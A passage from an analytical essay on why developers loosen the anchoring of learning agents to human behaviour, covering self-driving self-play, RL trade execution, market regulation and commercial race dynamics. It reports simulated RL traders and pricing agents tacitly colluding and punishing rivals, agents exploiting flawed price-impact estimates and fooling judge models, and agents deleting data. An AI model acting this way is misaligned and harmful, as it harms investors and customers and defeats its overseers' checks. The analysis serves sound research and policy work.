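A car trained on reward alone can also be dangerous among people even if it is safe among copies of itself. Like the self-play agents in Diplomacy, it may learn conventions that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, describes this mismatch as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

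*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data it takes to fix the problem. An earlier study, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), had found that a human anchor made self-play cars fit in better with recorded traffic, but its slow simulator made it hard to vary the amount of data.

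The 2026 experiment used a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers trained a reference policy by behavioral cloning on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, froze it, and penalized the self-play agent for diverging from it. They then tested each trained car in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes it had not seen.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
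|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, refined in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data helped little after that. The remaining collisions were also milder. With the anchor, 2% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without it. Serious injuries become much more likely above that level. But the anchored cars left the road somewhat more often, which the simple reward penalizes as heavily as a collision.

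The anchored cars also kept larger gaps and yielded more. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored cars, which drove very fast and swerved around traffic. A company that judged its cars by trip time would see the anchor as a drawback.

The penalty in this experiment measures divergence in the same direction as an imitation loss, so at equal weight it discourages rare, inhuman actions less than the usual KL penalty does. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from ordinary habits such as speed and following distance, which appear often even in a short recording.

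Replayed drivers can't react to the car, so the experiment tests whether the car fits in with what people did on one occasion, not whether a person could predict the car and respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would apply to real roads. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Not all researchers have concluded that self-play needs an anchor. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human driving data. It trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and gives each type its own rewards and physics.

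### Commercial practice in 2026

Physical Intelligence makes the most explicit business case for going beyond demonstrations. Its researchers call reinforcement learning perhaps the most direct path to performance good enough for real-world use. They mainly measure jobs finished per hour, which is close to what a customer pays for. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Physical Intelligence's method to humanoid robots for shops. Like the original, the adapted method treats every human correction as good and restarts each round from the pre-trained model.

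In trucking, PlusAI (2026) trains its self-driving software, SuperDrive, partly through self-play. The company argues that nobody can rehearse the hardest moments in traffic on the road. Like Waymo's, this is a safety argument, and it has some merit because imitation is weakest in rare and dangerous situations. Robot developers can therefore have both speed and safety as reasons to loosen the anchor, whereas the developers who dropped the penalty from reasoning models mostly cited performance.

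PlusAI's learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. Unlike a KL penalty, such a layer can rule out a path completely, however high its reward. But it covers only the dangers its designers wrote down. A collision check alone would allow the Tartu cars' detour around a red light as long as the oncoming lane was empty.

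## Trading

Trading firms can anchor an agent to the recorded decisions of human traders, much as robot developers use demonstrations. A simpler reference is a standard schedule that spreads an order over the day. Many firms also cap how much an agent may hold or lose. A cap rules out a few outcomes and leaves the rest unrestricted, so it works more like PlusAI's Guardrails than like a KL penalty.

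Execution means filling an order cheaply after someone else has decided what to trade. In *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), for example, the portfolio manager fixes the stock, the number of shares and the deadline, and the agent decides only when to trade them. The firm can compare the agent's trading costs with those of a standard schedule, which is a clearer benchmark than any it has for choosing what to buy.

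### Departing from a standard schedule

A large order pushes the price against the trader, so firms split it into pieces. With the simplest schedule, TWAP (time-weighted average price), they trade the same number of shares in every interval. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes TWAP as a standard algorithm at banks and hedge funds. With a VWAP (volume-weighted average price) schedule, firms trade more in the hours when the market is usually busier.

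According to *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), TWAP, which splits an order into equal pieces over time, has the lowest expected cost if prices move at random with constant volatility and each trade shifts the price in proportion to its size. The cost of this price shift grows with the square of the trade's size, so buying 800 shares and then 200 makes that cost 36% higher than buying 500 twice (800² + 200² versus 500² + 500²). An agent can beat TWAP only where real markets depart from these assumptions.

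A schedule prescribes an exact quantity, so an agent that ever traded a different quantity would have an infinite KL divergence from it. Developers therefore need to limit the departure in shares. If an agent may fall behind the schedule by at most a tenth of the order, and the price rises steadily by 1%, the delay costs at most 0.1% of the order's value. Developers can also use a participation cap, which limits the agent's share of market volume. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), a study of learned execution, uses one.

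The usual measure of cost is the implementation shortfall:

```
shortfall  =  side · ( average price of the order  −  market price at the start )
```

The side is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. If a stock trades at $50.00 when the order begins and the agent pays $50.05 on average, the shortfall is five cents a share, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent). In reinforcement learning, a lower shortfall earns a higher reward.

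*RL-Exec* (2025) compares a trained agent with TWAP on recorded bitcoin prices from 27 days in February 2020. The agent had to sell a fixed amount within a set time.

| Time allowed | Agent's advantage over TWAP (basis points) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.3 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| 1 hour | 7.6 | 4.7 to 10.7 |
| 2 hours | 23.0 | 18.0 to 28.4 |

The results against a volume-based schedule were almost the same. On a $1 million sale, the 30-minute advantage is worth $200 to $300 after modeled trading costs. A firm that traded $1 billion a day and kept the whole advantage would gain about $56 million a year, which is a strong incentive to depart from the schedule.

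The agent's results varied more from day to day than the schedule's, because it waited for good moments to sell. Its advantage grew tenfold when it had four times as long to sell, so much of that advantage probably came from predicting prices rather than from disturbing the market less. Skill at predicting one month of bitcoin prices may not last. *TT-DAC-PS* warns that comparisons between learning methods can depend heavily on market conditions and test procedures.

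Still, 27 days were enough to measure an advantage in execution. Judging an agent that chooses investments takes far longer. Suppose it beats a market index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average would be two standard errors above zero only after about 100 years of results. A firm that loosens the anchor on such an agent may never find out whether performance improved.

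Reinforcement learning also has uses in market making and hedging. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the spread between them. The agent adjusts both prices, and a limit on its inventory keeps it from holding too much when the market falls. In hedging, a bank that has sold an option holds some of the underlying stock to offset its risk. A textbook formula gives the amount, but following it exactly requires constant trading. An agent that uses the formula as a reference can learn when a small mismatch costs less than another trade.

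### Why historical data protects poorly

Past trades are a weak anchor partly because they may not include the events that matter most. Suppose a strategy earns $10,000 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $20 million on the other. On average it loses about $10,000 a day. But a year of 250 trading days has a 78% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the record shows only profits. An agent that imitates this trader copies the risk along with the profits. Staying close to human behavior offers little protection here, because human traders take this kind of risk fairly often.

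When markets change, anchoring also keeps a trading agent close to behavior that used to work. An agent that learned from human trades in calm years has few examples to imitate in a crisis, and a profitable pattern tends to disappear once enough traders use it.

A large agent adds a further problem because its orders move market prices. The recorded prices it learned from can't respond to those orders, just as the replayed drivers in tests of self-driving cars couldn't respond to the car. Researchers try to correct for this by adding an estimate of the agent's effect on the price. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* adds both an immediate effect and one that carries over to later trades.

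Estimates of price impact are most reliable for orders of typical size. An estimate based on orders that made up 1% of market volume may be badly wrong for an agent that accounts for 20%. The agent can also learn to exploit the estimate's errors, which makes simulated profit a faulty proxy reward. These estimates don't predict how rivals will behave once they notice the agent's habits.

### Collusion that nobody programmed

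Even an accurate profit figure can reward behavior that harms the market. The best-known evidence comes from simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Sellers set prices by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. They set prices repeatedly and could see one another's past prices, but could not otherwise communicate.

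The pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. In the main experiments, with two sellers, they typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit they could have made by setting prices jointly. They sustained the high prices by punishing price cuts. If one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues found similar results with more sellers, unequal costs and several kinds of uncertainty.

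Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a stock is worth $1.20 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $0.10, and both pay the final price.

| Behavior | Shares each trader buys | Price increase | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 and 4,000 | $0.80 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 and 3,000 | $0.60 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
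| One holds back and the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $0.75 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

A trader who cheats gains $225 once. If the other trader responds by competing, the cheater earns $200 less in each later round than by holding back, so two such rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Other investors lose too, because the price now reflects half of what the traders know instead of two-thirds.

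In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found this kind of restraint in simulated markets where informed traders used reinforcement learning. The traders earned more than competition would allow, without agreement, communication or intent. One of the two mechanisms the paper identifies is a price trigger. A trader can see the price but not a rival's orders, so it treats a larger price move than expected as a sign of cheating and responds by trading aggressively for a while. This works only when there is little random trading to hide the cheating, and when many investors trade without regard to information about the stock's value.

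The other mechanism, which they call over-pruning bias, is a mistake the algorithms share. A large order exposes an algorithm to bigger random gains and losses. After an unlucky loss, the algorithm lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Algorithms that learn in the same way all become too cautious and profit from one another's caution. In another version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that this mechanism persists even when prices are highly efficient, and that liquidity and the information in prices can both fall.

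Market makers can reach a similar result by keeping their spreads wide. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes simulations by Cont and Xiong in which learning market makers settled on spreads above the competitive level.

These simulations are much simpler than real markets, and some critics doubt that the results would carry over. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some Q-learning results disappear when noise is added. It also notes that better learning might make collusion harder, because agents that explore more would find profitable ways to cheat. Over-pruning depends on noise, which partly answers the first objection, but a better learner might not over-prune.

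Another objection is that learning takes too long. Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that simulated sellers using a newer algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. A shop that changes its prices daily would take 137 years to complete 50,000 rounds. A trading agent that made one decision per second would complete them in just over two trading days, although a real market might change before the agent's rivals had learned to respond.

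Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. The distinction matters for blame and for antitrust cases, where courts usually look for an agreement, but it matters less to an investor who gets a worse price either way.

An anchor to competitive human traders would do little to prevent collusion. If human order sizes in the example vary around 4,000 shares with a standard deviation of 1,000, an agent that moves its average to 3,000 diverges by only 0.5 nats per order. Each order would look ordinary, because people often place orders of 3,000 shares. The firm also has little reason to tighten the anchor, since collusion earns it real profit at others' expense.

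More recent work suggests that agents that plan ahead could do something more harmful than hold back. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

### Language models and shared mistakes

There is little public evidence on how well language models trade. In the autumn of 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After just over two weeks, two were ahead and four had lost about 30% to 60%. A single contest this short can't separate skill from luck, but it shows that these models could take large risks when nothing limited them. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) tested language models in a simulated stock market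 and found that they followed the strategies in their instructions, such as value investing or trend following.

Central banks worry more about what happens when many firms use the same few models. The mistakes of independent traders partly cancel out. Suppose each of 100 traders has a 1% chance of selling in response to a false signal. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more sell is less than one in ten million. If they all rely on one model that makes the mistake 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that all 100 sell at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that market rules that work well with random traders may fail when traders' errors are correlated.

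Anchoring can make this problem worse. If competing firms keep their agents close to the same base model, or to models trained on the same historical trades, each agent may look safe by itself while all of them respond alike in a crisis. Similarity to others mostly helped agents coordinate in games and robotics, but in a market it can lead them all to sell at once, with no one left to buy.

To study the risk, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare language models acting as portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS launched the project in June 2026 and has not announced results.

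Officials have quickly grown more concerned. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned of the danger of traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

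Actual use seems more modest. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said in the autumn that agents were beginning to take on more discretion over trading strategies.

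Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of British financial firms. Of those that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% used agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% reported broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services generally, so these figures don't show how many agents place trades.

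Trading firms publish almost nothing about how they train their agents, including the rewards the agents maximize, the reference policies the firms use and how far the agents have moved from those policies. This secrecy is unsurprising, since a profitable method loses value when rivals copy it. The published results on execution and collusion come from simulations and recorded prices, and outsiders can't tell whether firms are loosening their agents' anchoring to human behavior in live markets.

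### What legal limits can and can't do

Regulators require firms to put hard limits on a trading agent, but not to keep its behavior close to that of humans. Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must automatically check each order before sending it and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like an error. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

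The loss at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why the checks must be automatic. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update made Knight's system, which followed programmed rules and did not learn, send millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, an average of about $170,000 per second. At that rate, if someone took two minutes to find the kill switch, the firm would lose another $20 million.

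A pre-trade check blocks any order that would exceed the agent's position limit, however high the reward, but within the limit the agent is free to do whatever earns the most reward. It can use its whole limit on a single risky bet every day, even if human traders went near the limit only once a year. An anchor to human behavior would discourage this, while the pre-trade check would pass every order. A limit on one firm's orders also may not prevent many firms from selling at the same time.

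These limits are even less likely to catch collusion. Most pre-trade checks flag orders that are too large or priced far from the market. The two traders in the example collude by buying 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, which puts both further below any size limit. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the collusion either, because it depends on how the other agents respond.

Kill switches have drawbacks. Canceling a market maker's orders removes offers that other traders may need, and stopping a hedging agent leaves the bank with a risk that nobody is offsetting. The person in charge also has to recognize that something is wrong. Hall argued in 2024 that managers who choose a complex trading system are responsible for understanding it, and that trading algorithms need "internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch", according to Global Trading's *Monsters in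 the deep?*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), Brunnermeier doubts that people will always be able to understand or predict such agents, and proposes separating markets so that some can keep running on human decisions.

Breeden raises the possibility of a market-wide kill switch and of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Such goals could in principle penalize collusion and herding, which limits on single orders miss. They would also lower the profit of any firm that adopted them before its competitors did.

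## How far commercial pressure explains the loosening

Caution can cost any AI developer profit if its competitors are less careful, not only a trading firm. The argument that this pressure loosens anchors has four premises:

1. Anchoring costs measured performance or computing power.
2. Buyers and investors see an agent's performance but not the protection an anchor provides.
3. Rivals can loosen their anchors too.
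4. Each developer therefore loosens more than it would if it had no rivals.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish, because a developer may also remove an anchor that is no longer useful, and would then do so with or without rivals.

### A market with two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell coding agents in a market with $100 million a year in profit. If both anchor their agents tightly, or both loosely, they split the profit evenly. If only one loosens, its agent scores higher and that company takes $70 million. A loosely anchored agent also causes an average of $30 million in damage a year, for example by deleting data. Its developer pays $10 million of this in refunds and repairs, and customers and outsiders bear the rest. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of dollars.

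| | B keeps a tight anchor | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps a tight anchor | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| A loosens | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns $10 million more by loosening, and the same is true for B. So both loosen and earn $40 million instead of $50 million, while other people suffer $40 million of damage.

A company with no rival would keep the tight anchor. If loosening it produced a better agent, the company could raise prices enough to earn another $5 million, but it would still bear $10 million of damage.

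| Situation | Change in a developer's profit from loosening ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Two rivals, as above | +10 |
| One developer without a rival | −5 |
| Disclosure, which narrows the 70–30 split to 55–45 | −5 |
| Liability for all the damage | −10 |
| A joint pledge that nobody checks | +10 |
| A shared rule with a 25% chance of detection and a $60 million fine | −5 |

Disclosure works only if buyers care about what they learn. If most of the damage falls on outsiders, the split might narrow only to 65–35, and loosening would still be profitable. Liability has to cover enough of the damage to make loosening unprofitable. If victims recovered only half of the $20 million they bear, a loose developer would pay $20 million in total, the same amount it gains in sales. A shared rule needs inspections, because each company earns more by breaking a pledge that nobody checks.

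In this example, competition changes the developer's decision only if loosening would cost it between $5 million and $20 million in damage. Below that range, the developer would loosen even without a rival, and above it, neither rival would loosen. For a math problem with an accurate answer key, the damage may be close to zero, and loosening is then good engineering. No developer has published the figures needed to tell whether a real agent falls in this range.

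### What an anchor costs

To calculate a KL penalty, a developer runs every sampled response through a frozen copy of the reference model. At 16 bits per parameter, the copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes. Standard training of such a model needs about 512 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, so the reference adds about an eighth to the memory required. It also adds roughly a quarter to the arithmetic, since generating a token and learning from it take about eight operations per parameter and scoring it with the reference takes two more. Training time usually grows by less than a quarter, because generating text one token at a time uses the chips inefficiently.

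Developers can avoid some of this cost by moving the reference to cheaper memory between uses. If they train only a small set of added weights, they can also switch those off to recover the reference without storing a second copy. Dropping the reference still saves considerable memory for the largest models. A 16-bit copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture, the training recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use no KL penalty and no reference policy.

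Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, give the saving as one reason to drop the penalty. They wanted models to solve math problems with less text, so they sampled a model's own answers, kept the correct ones below a length limit, and trained the model on those. The average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. Training took about half the memory and half the time per step of the methods they compared it with. But they changed several things besides the penalty, so these figures overstate how much memory and time the reference model uses.

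The evidence that loosening improves performance is mixed. Zhipu said it removed the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning training to speed up improvement, and the TMAX team got lower reward with a small penalty than without one. In StarCraft II, by contrast, a penalty for departing from human play made AlphaStar much stronger. Premise 1 is well supported for reasoning and terminal work, where most of the recent loosening happened, but it doesn't hold in every domain.

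### What buyers can see

Customers can compare agents by benchmark score, speed and price much more easily than by how often they cause rare harms. Suppose loosening the anchor raises the rate of a destructive error from one in a million tasks to one in 100,000. A customer who runs 10,000 tasks a year would see no such error in 99% of years with the tightly anchored agent and in about 90% with the loosely anchored one. A year without an error is therefore very weak evidence of which agent the customer bought.

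Premise 2 fails when human-like behavior is part of what customers pay for. Zhipu kept answers by human experts in GLM-5's chat training because people dislike verbose, formulaic text. A passenger can feel a self-driving car swerve, and other drivers need to predict what it will do. In such cases a company can profit from an anchor. But these anchors cover ordinary habits such as tone and following distance, and a company could keep them all while removing protection against harms that customers seldom see.

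Outsiders can measure some of the loosening when a developer releases the weights of both the starting model and the trained one. They can run the two models on the same tasks and calculate the divergence, much as the Qwen Pilot Team did for models trained on mathematics. With a closed model, customers have to rely on what the developer publishes.

### Money for learning without human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for moving beyond human data. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that this data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't yet discovered. They also argue that an agent can't discover strategies that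 its human judge underrates if the judge must rate each action before seeing its consequences.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes rewarding agents for measured results, such as exam scores, energy consumption or profit, instead of relying on human judgments of their actions. Its example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million through practice.

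Silver and Sutton concede that this makes some risks worse. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to interpret. Their main safeguard is a reward that changes with feedback. A neural network would combine measured signals to suit the user's goal, and developers would adjust it when people showed concern or dissatisfaction. This could correct mistakes that people notice in time. Anchoring agents to human behavior also gives some protection against mistakes that nobody has noticed, and the proposal offers no substitute for that protection.

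Investors soon put a lot of money behind the idea. Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed round ever. The round valued the company at $5.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Lightspeed and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund joined. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Lightspeed, describes the planned system as one that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience".

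Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton has also left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab. Oak Lab wants agents to keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

The funding shows that investors will pay for the prospect of performance beyond human data, but not that they persuaded Silver to abandon that data. He had already argued in 2017, with AlphaGo Zero, that human examples can limit an agent. He also has a scientific motive. Physics World quotes him as saying that giving AI existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

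Still, investors can loosen the anchoring without changing anyone's mind. If they give more money to researchers who want to leave human data behind than to those who don't, more agents will be built without it. But a team that plans to have its agents discover everything from scratch can change that plan when it meets a hard problem. Three of the six "cofounders" who joined Ineffable in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which got much of its strength from human games.

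### Do rivals make the difference?

Premise 3 is easy to accept, because loosening a KL penalty usually means lowering one number, its coefficient β. Lambert notes that Ai2's public training code applies a β of 0.05, and Ai2 set it to zero for TMAX. Several developers have published complete recipes without a penalty, so a developer that gains a lead by loosening its anchor may keep that lead only until rivals loosen theirs. A developer that keeps its anchor, however, stays behind as long as it does.

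Testing premise 4 would require comparing developers that have rivals with similar developers that have none. The nearest available comparison is with groups that sell nothing, and they have dropped the penalty too. TMAX came from a nonprofit institute and a university. Zhao and colleagues are mostly academics, with one co-author at the Chinese company Tencent. These groups still compete, since researchers also want the best benchmark scores, and Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ten others. They may also copy recipes that companies developed under pressure. But a developer clearly doesn't need commercial rivals to drop the penalty.

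Their reasons are technical. Zhao and colleagues use the usual argument from verifiable rewards and extend it to the length of an answer, which a program can also check. Lambert says that when training fails on long tasks with many tool calls, the main cause is drift from the sampling policy, which a penalty for moving away from the original model isn't meant to prevent.

Developers can hold such reasons sincerely and still be mistaken. The TMAX team had nothing to sell, yet it removed the anchor, and a later review found gaps in most of its checks. Overconfidence in a check is therefore a third explanation for loosening, alongside rivalry and sound engineering. Disclosure to buyers would do little to prevent this mistake if the developer didn't know about the weakness either.

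### Liability, regulation and reputation

Liability makes loosening less profitable if victims can trace the damage to the agent, which is easy for a deleted database but not for a gradual increase in subtle bugs. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability discourages ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. In the two-developer example, a developer with a loose anchor tightens it only if it is liable for more than two-thirds of the damage.

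Existing regulation mostly concerns what an agent does. Trading rules block oversized orders, and driving regulators look at crashes and behavior on the road, so a firm can comply with both and still loosen its anchor. Inspecting how agents are trained would address the loosening more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed his company, Anthropic, to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they can assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. An evaluator with that access could find out which reference a developer used, how strong the penalty was and whether the developer reset the reference.

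Dario Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed making such access a legal requirement, along with risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the pace of development. None of these proposals would limit how far an agent's behavior can depart from human behavior. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors would need government support, so companies that agreed on such a limit among themselves might face legal problems.

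Reputation can also favor caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes a pressure against it. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

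This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only for practices that outsiders know about. If a company keeps its β secret, no candidate can turn down its offer because β is too small.

### Anthropic's delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay runs from November to January, at least six weeks, and is meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will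 extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The delay is relevant to premise 4 because it suggests that a company can accept a commercial cost for the sake of safety while its rivals are close behind. It doesn't concern anchoring directly, since a model could start pretraining six weeks late and still go through reinforcement learning without any anchoring penalty.

Investors didn't obviously punish the delay, either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it was announced, though this is weak evidence because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved it. Anthropic could also get credit for the delay because it was public, whereas a company that quietly kept a strong KL penalty would accept a disadvantage without getting any credit for it.

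The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate covers only timing, so it doesn't count any safety improvements Anthropic makes during the delay.

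Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

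Outsiders can't easily verify what a company gives up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

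Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic made a similar point about pauses, saying that all the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. One critic in the article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. In an account of a proposed pause, Fudan University says that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety goals. A developer that alone kept its agents tightly anchored to human behavior would be in much the same position, although its own agents would do less damage.

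### Telling pressure from technique

Developers' reports show that several of them weakened or removed the penalty, and some did so to get faster or larger gains. Any claim that a rival's behavior caused these decisions is an inference. No developer gives competition as the reason in its published recipe, but a company would be unlikely to write that in a technical report.

Mathematics and code are a poor test of whether commercial pressure explains the loosening, because rewards are most reliable there and buyers also compare scores most closely. Either factor could explain DeepSeek's use of a weaker penalty for mathematics.

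| | Buyers compare scores closely | Few buyers compare scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reward | Both predict loosening | Only technique predicts loosening |
| Unreliable reward | Only pressure predicts loosening | Neither predicts loosening |

GLM-5 comes closest to a case that only commercial pressure would explain. Zhipu removed the penalty from reasoning training even though it used judge models, which an agent can fool, to grade some of the tasks. But Zhipu may have trusted its judges, just as the TMAX team trusted its checks. Distinguishing pressure from overconfidence would require knowing what the developer believed at the time.

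Internal records could settle how far commercial pressure explains the loosening. The strongest evidence of pressure would be an experiment in which the penalty reduced cheating, followed by a decision to remove it anyway before a launch. Pressure would also be a likelier explanation if a company repeatedly weakened its anchors soon after rivals released better models, with no new evidence that its rewards were reliable, or if a company tightened its anchors again after a disclosure or liability rule took effect, with no change in its training methods. If a stricter second check instead showed that the penalty reduced real performance and didn't prevent any cheating, technical reasons would be enough to explain its removal.

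Part of this evidence would be easy to collect. Lambert's lecture includes a training run of about a million episodes on OLMo 2, one of Ai2's open models. The researchers set β to zero but still logged the divergence from the reference throughout. A company can therefore remove the penalty and still measure how far its agent has moved.

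## Signs that a deployment has left the protected range

Closeness to human behavior limits bad outcomes only within a protected range. A deployment stays within that range only while the agent behaves much like the reference policy, the situation resembles those in the human data, and the reference policy is a good guide to what people would do in that situation. Developers can't directly measure whether a deployment has left the range, so they have to infer it from signs.

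| Premise | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The agent is close to the reference | High total KL divergence per episode; actions that the reference finds very improbable; performance above the best demonstrator |
| The situation is familiar | Large distance from the training data; offline tests that stop predicting live results; reasoning that no longer depends on the input |
| The reference is a good guide there | Disagreement among several reference models; a widening gap between proxy reward and human review; solutions that experts cannot explain or check |

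The sorting is approximate. A gap between proxy reward and human review, for example, can follow from the failure of any premise.

### Has the agent moved away from the reference?

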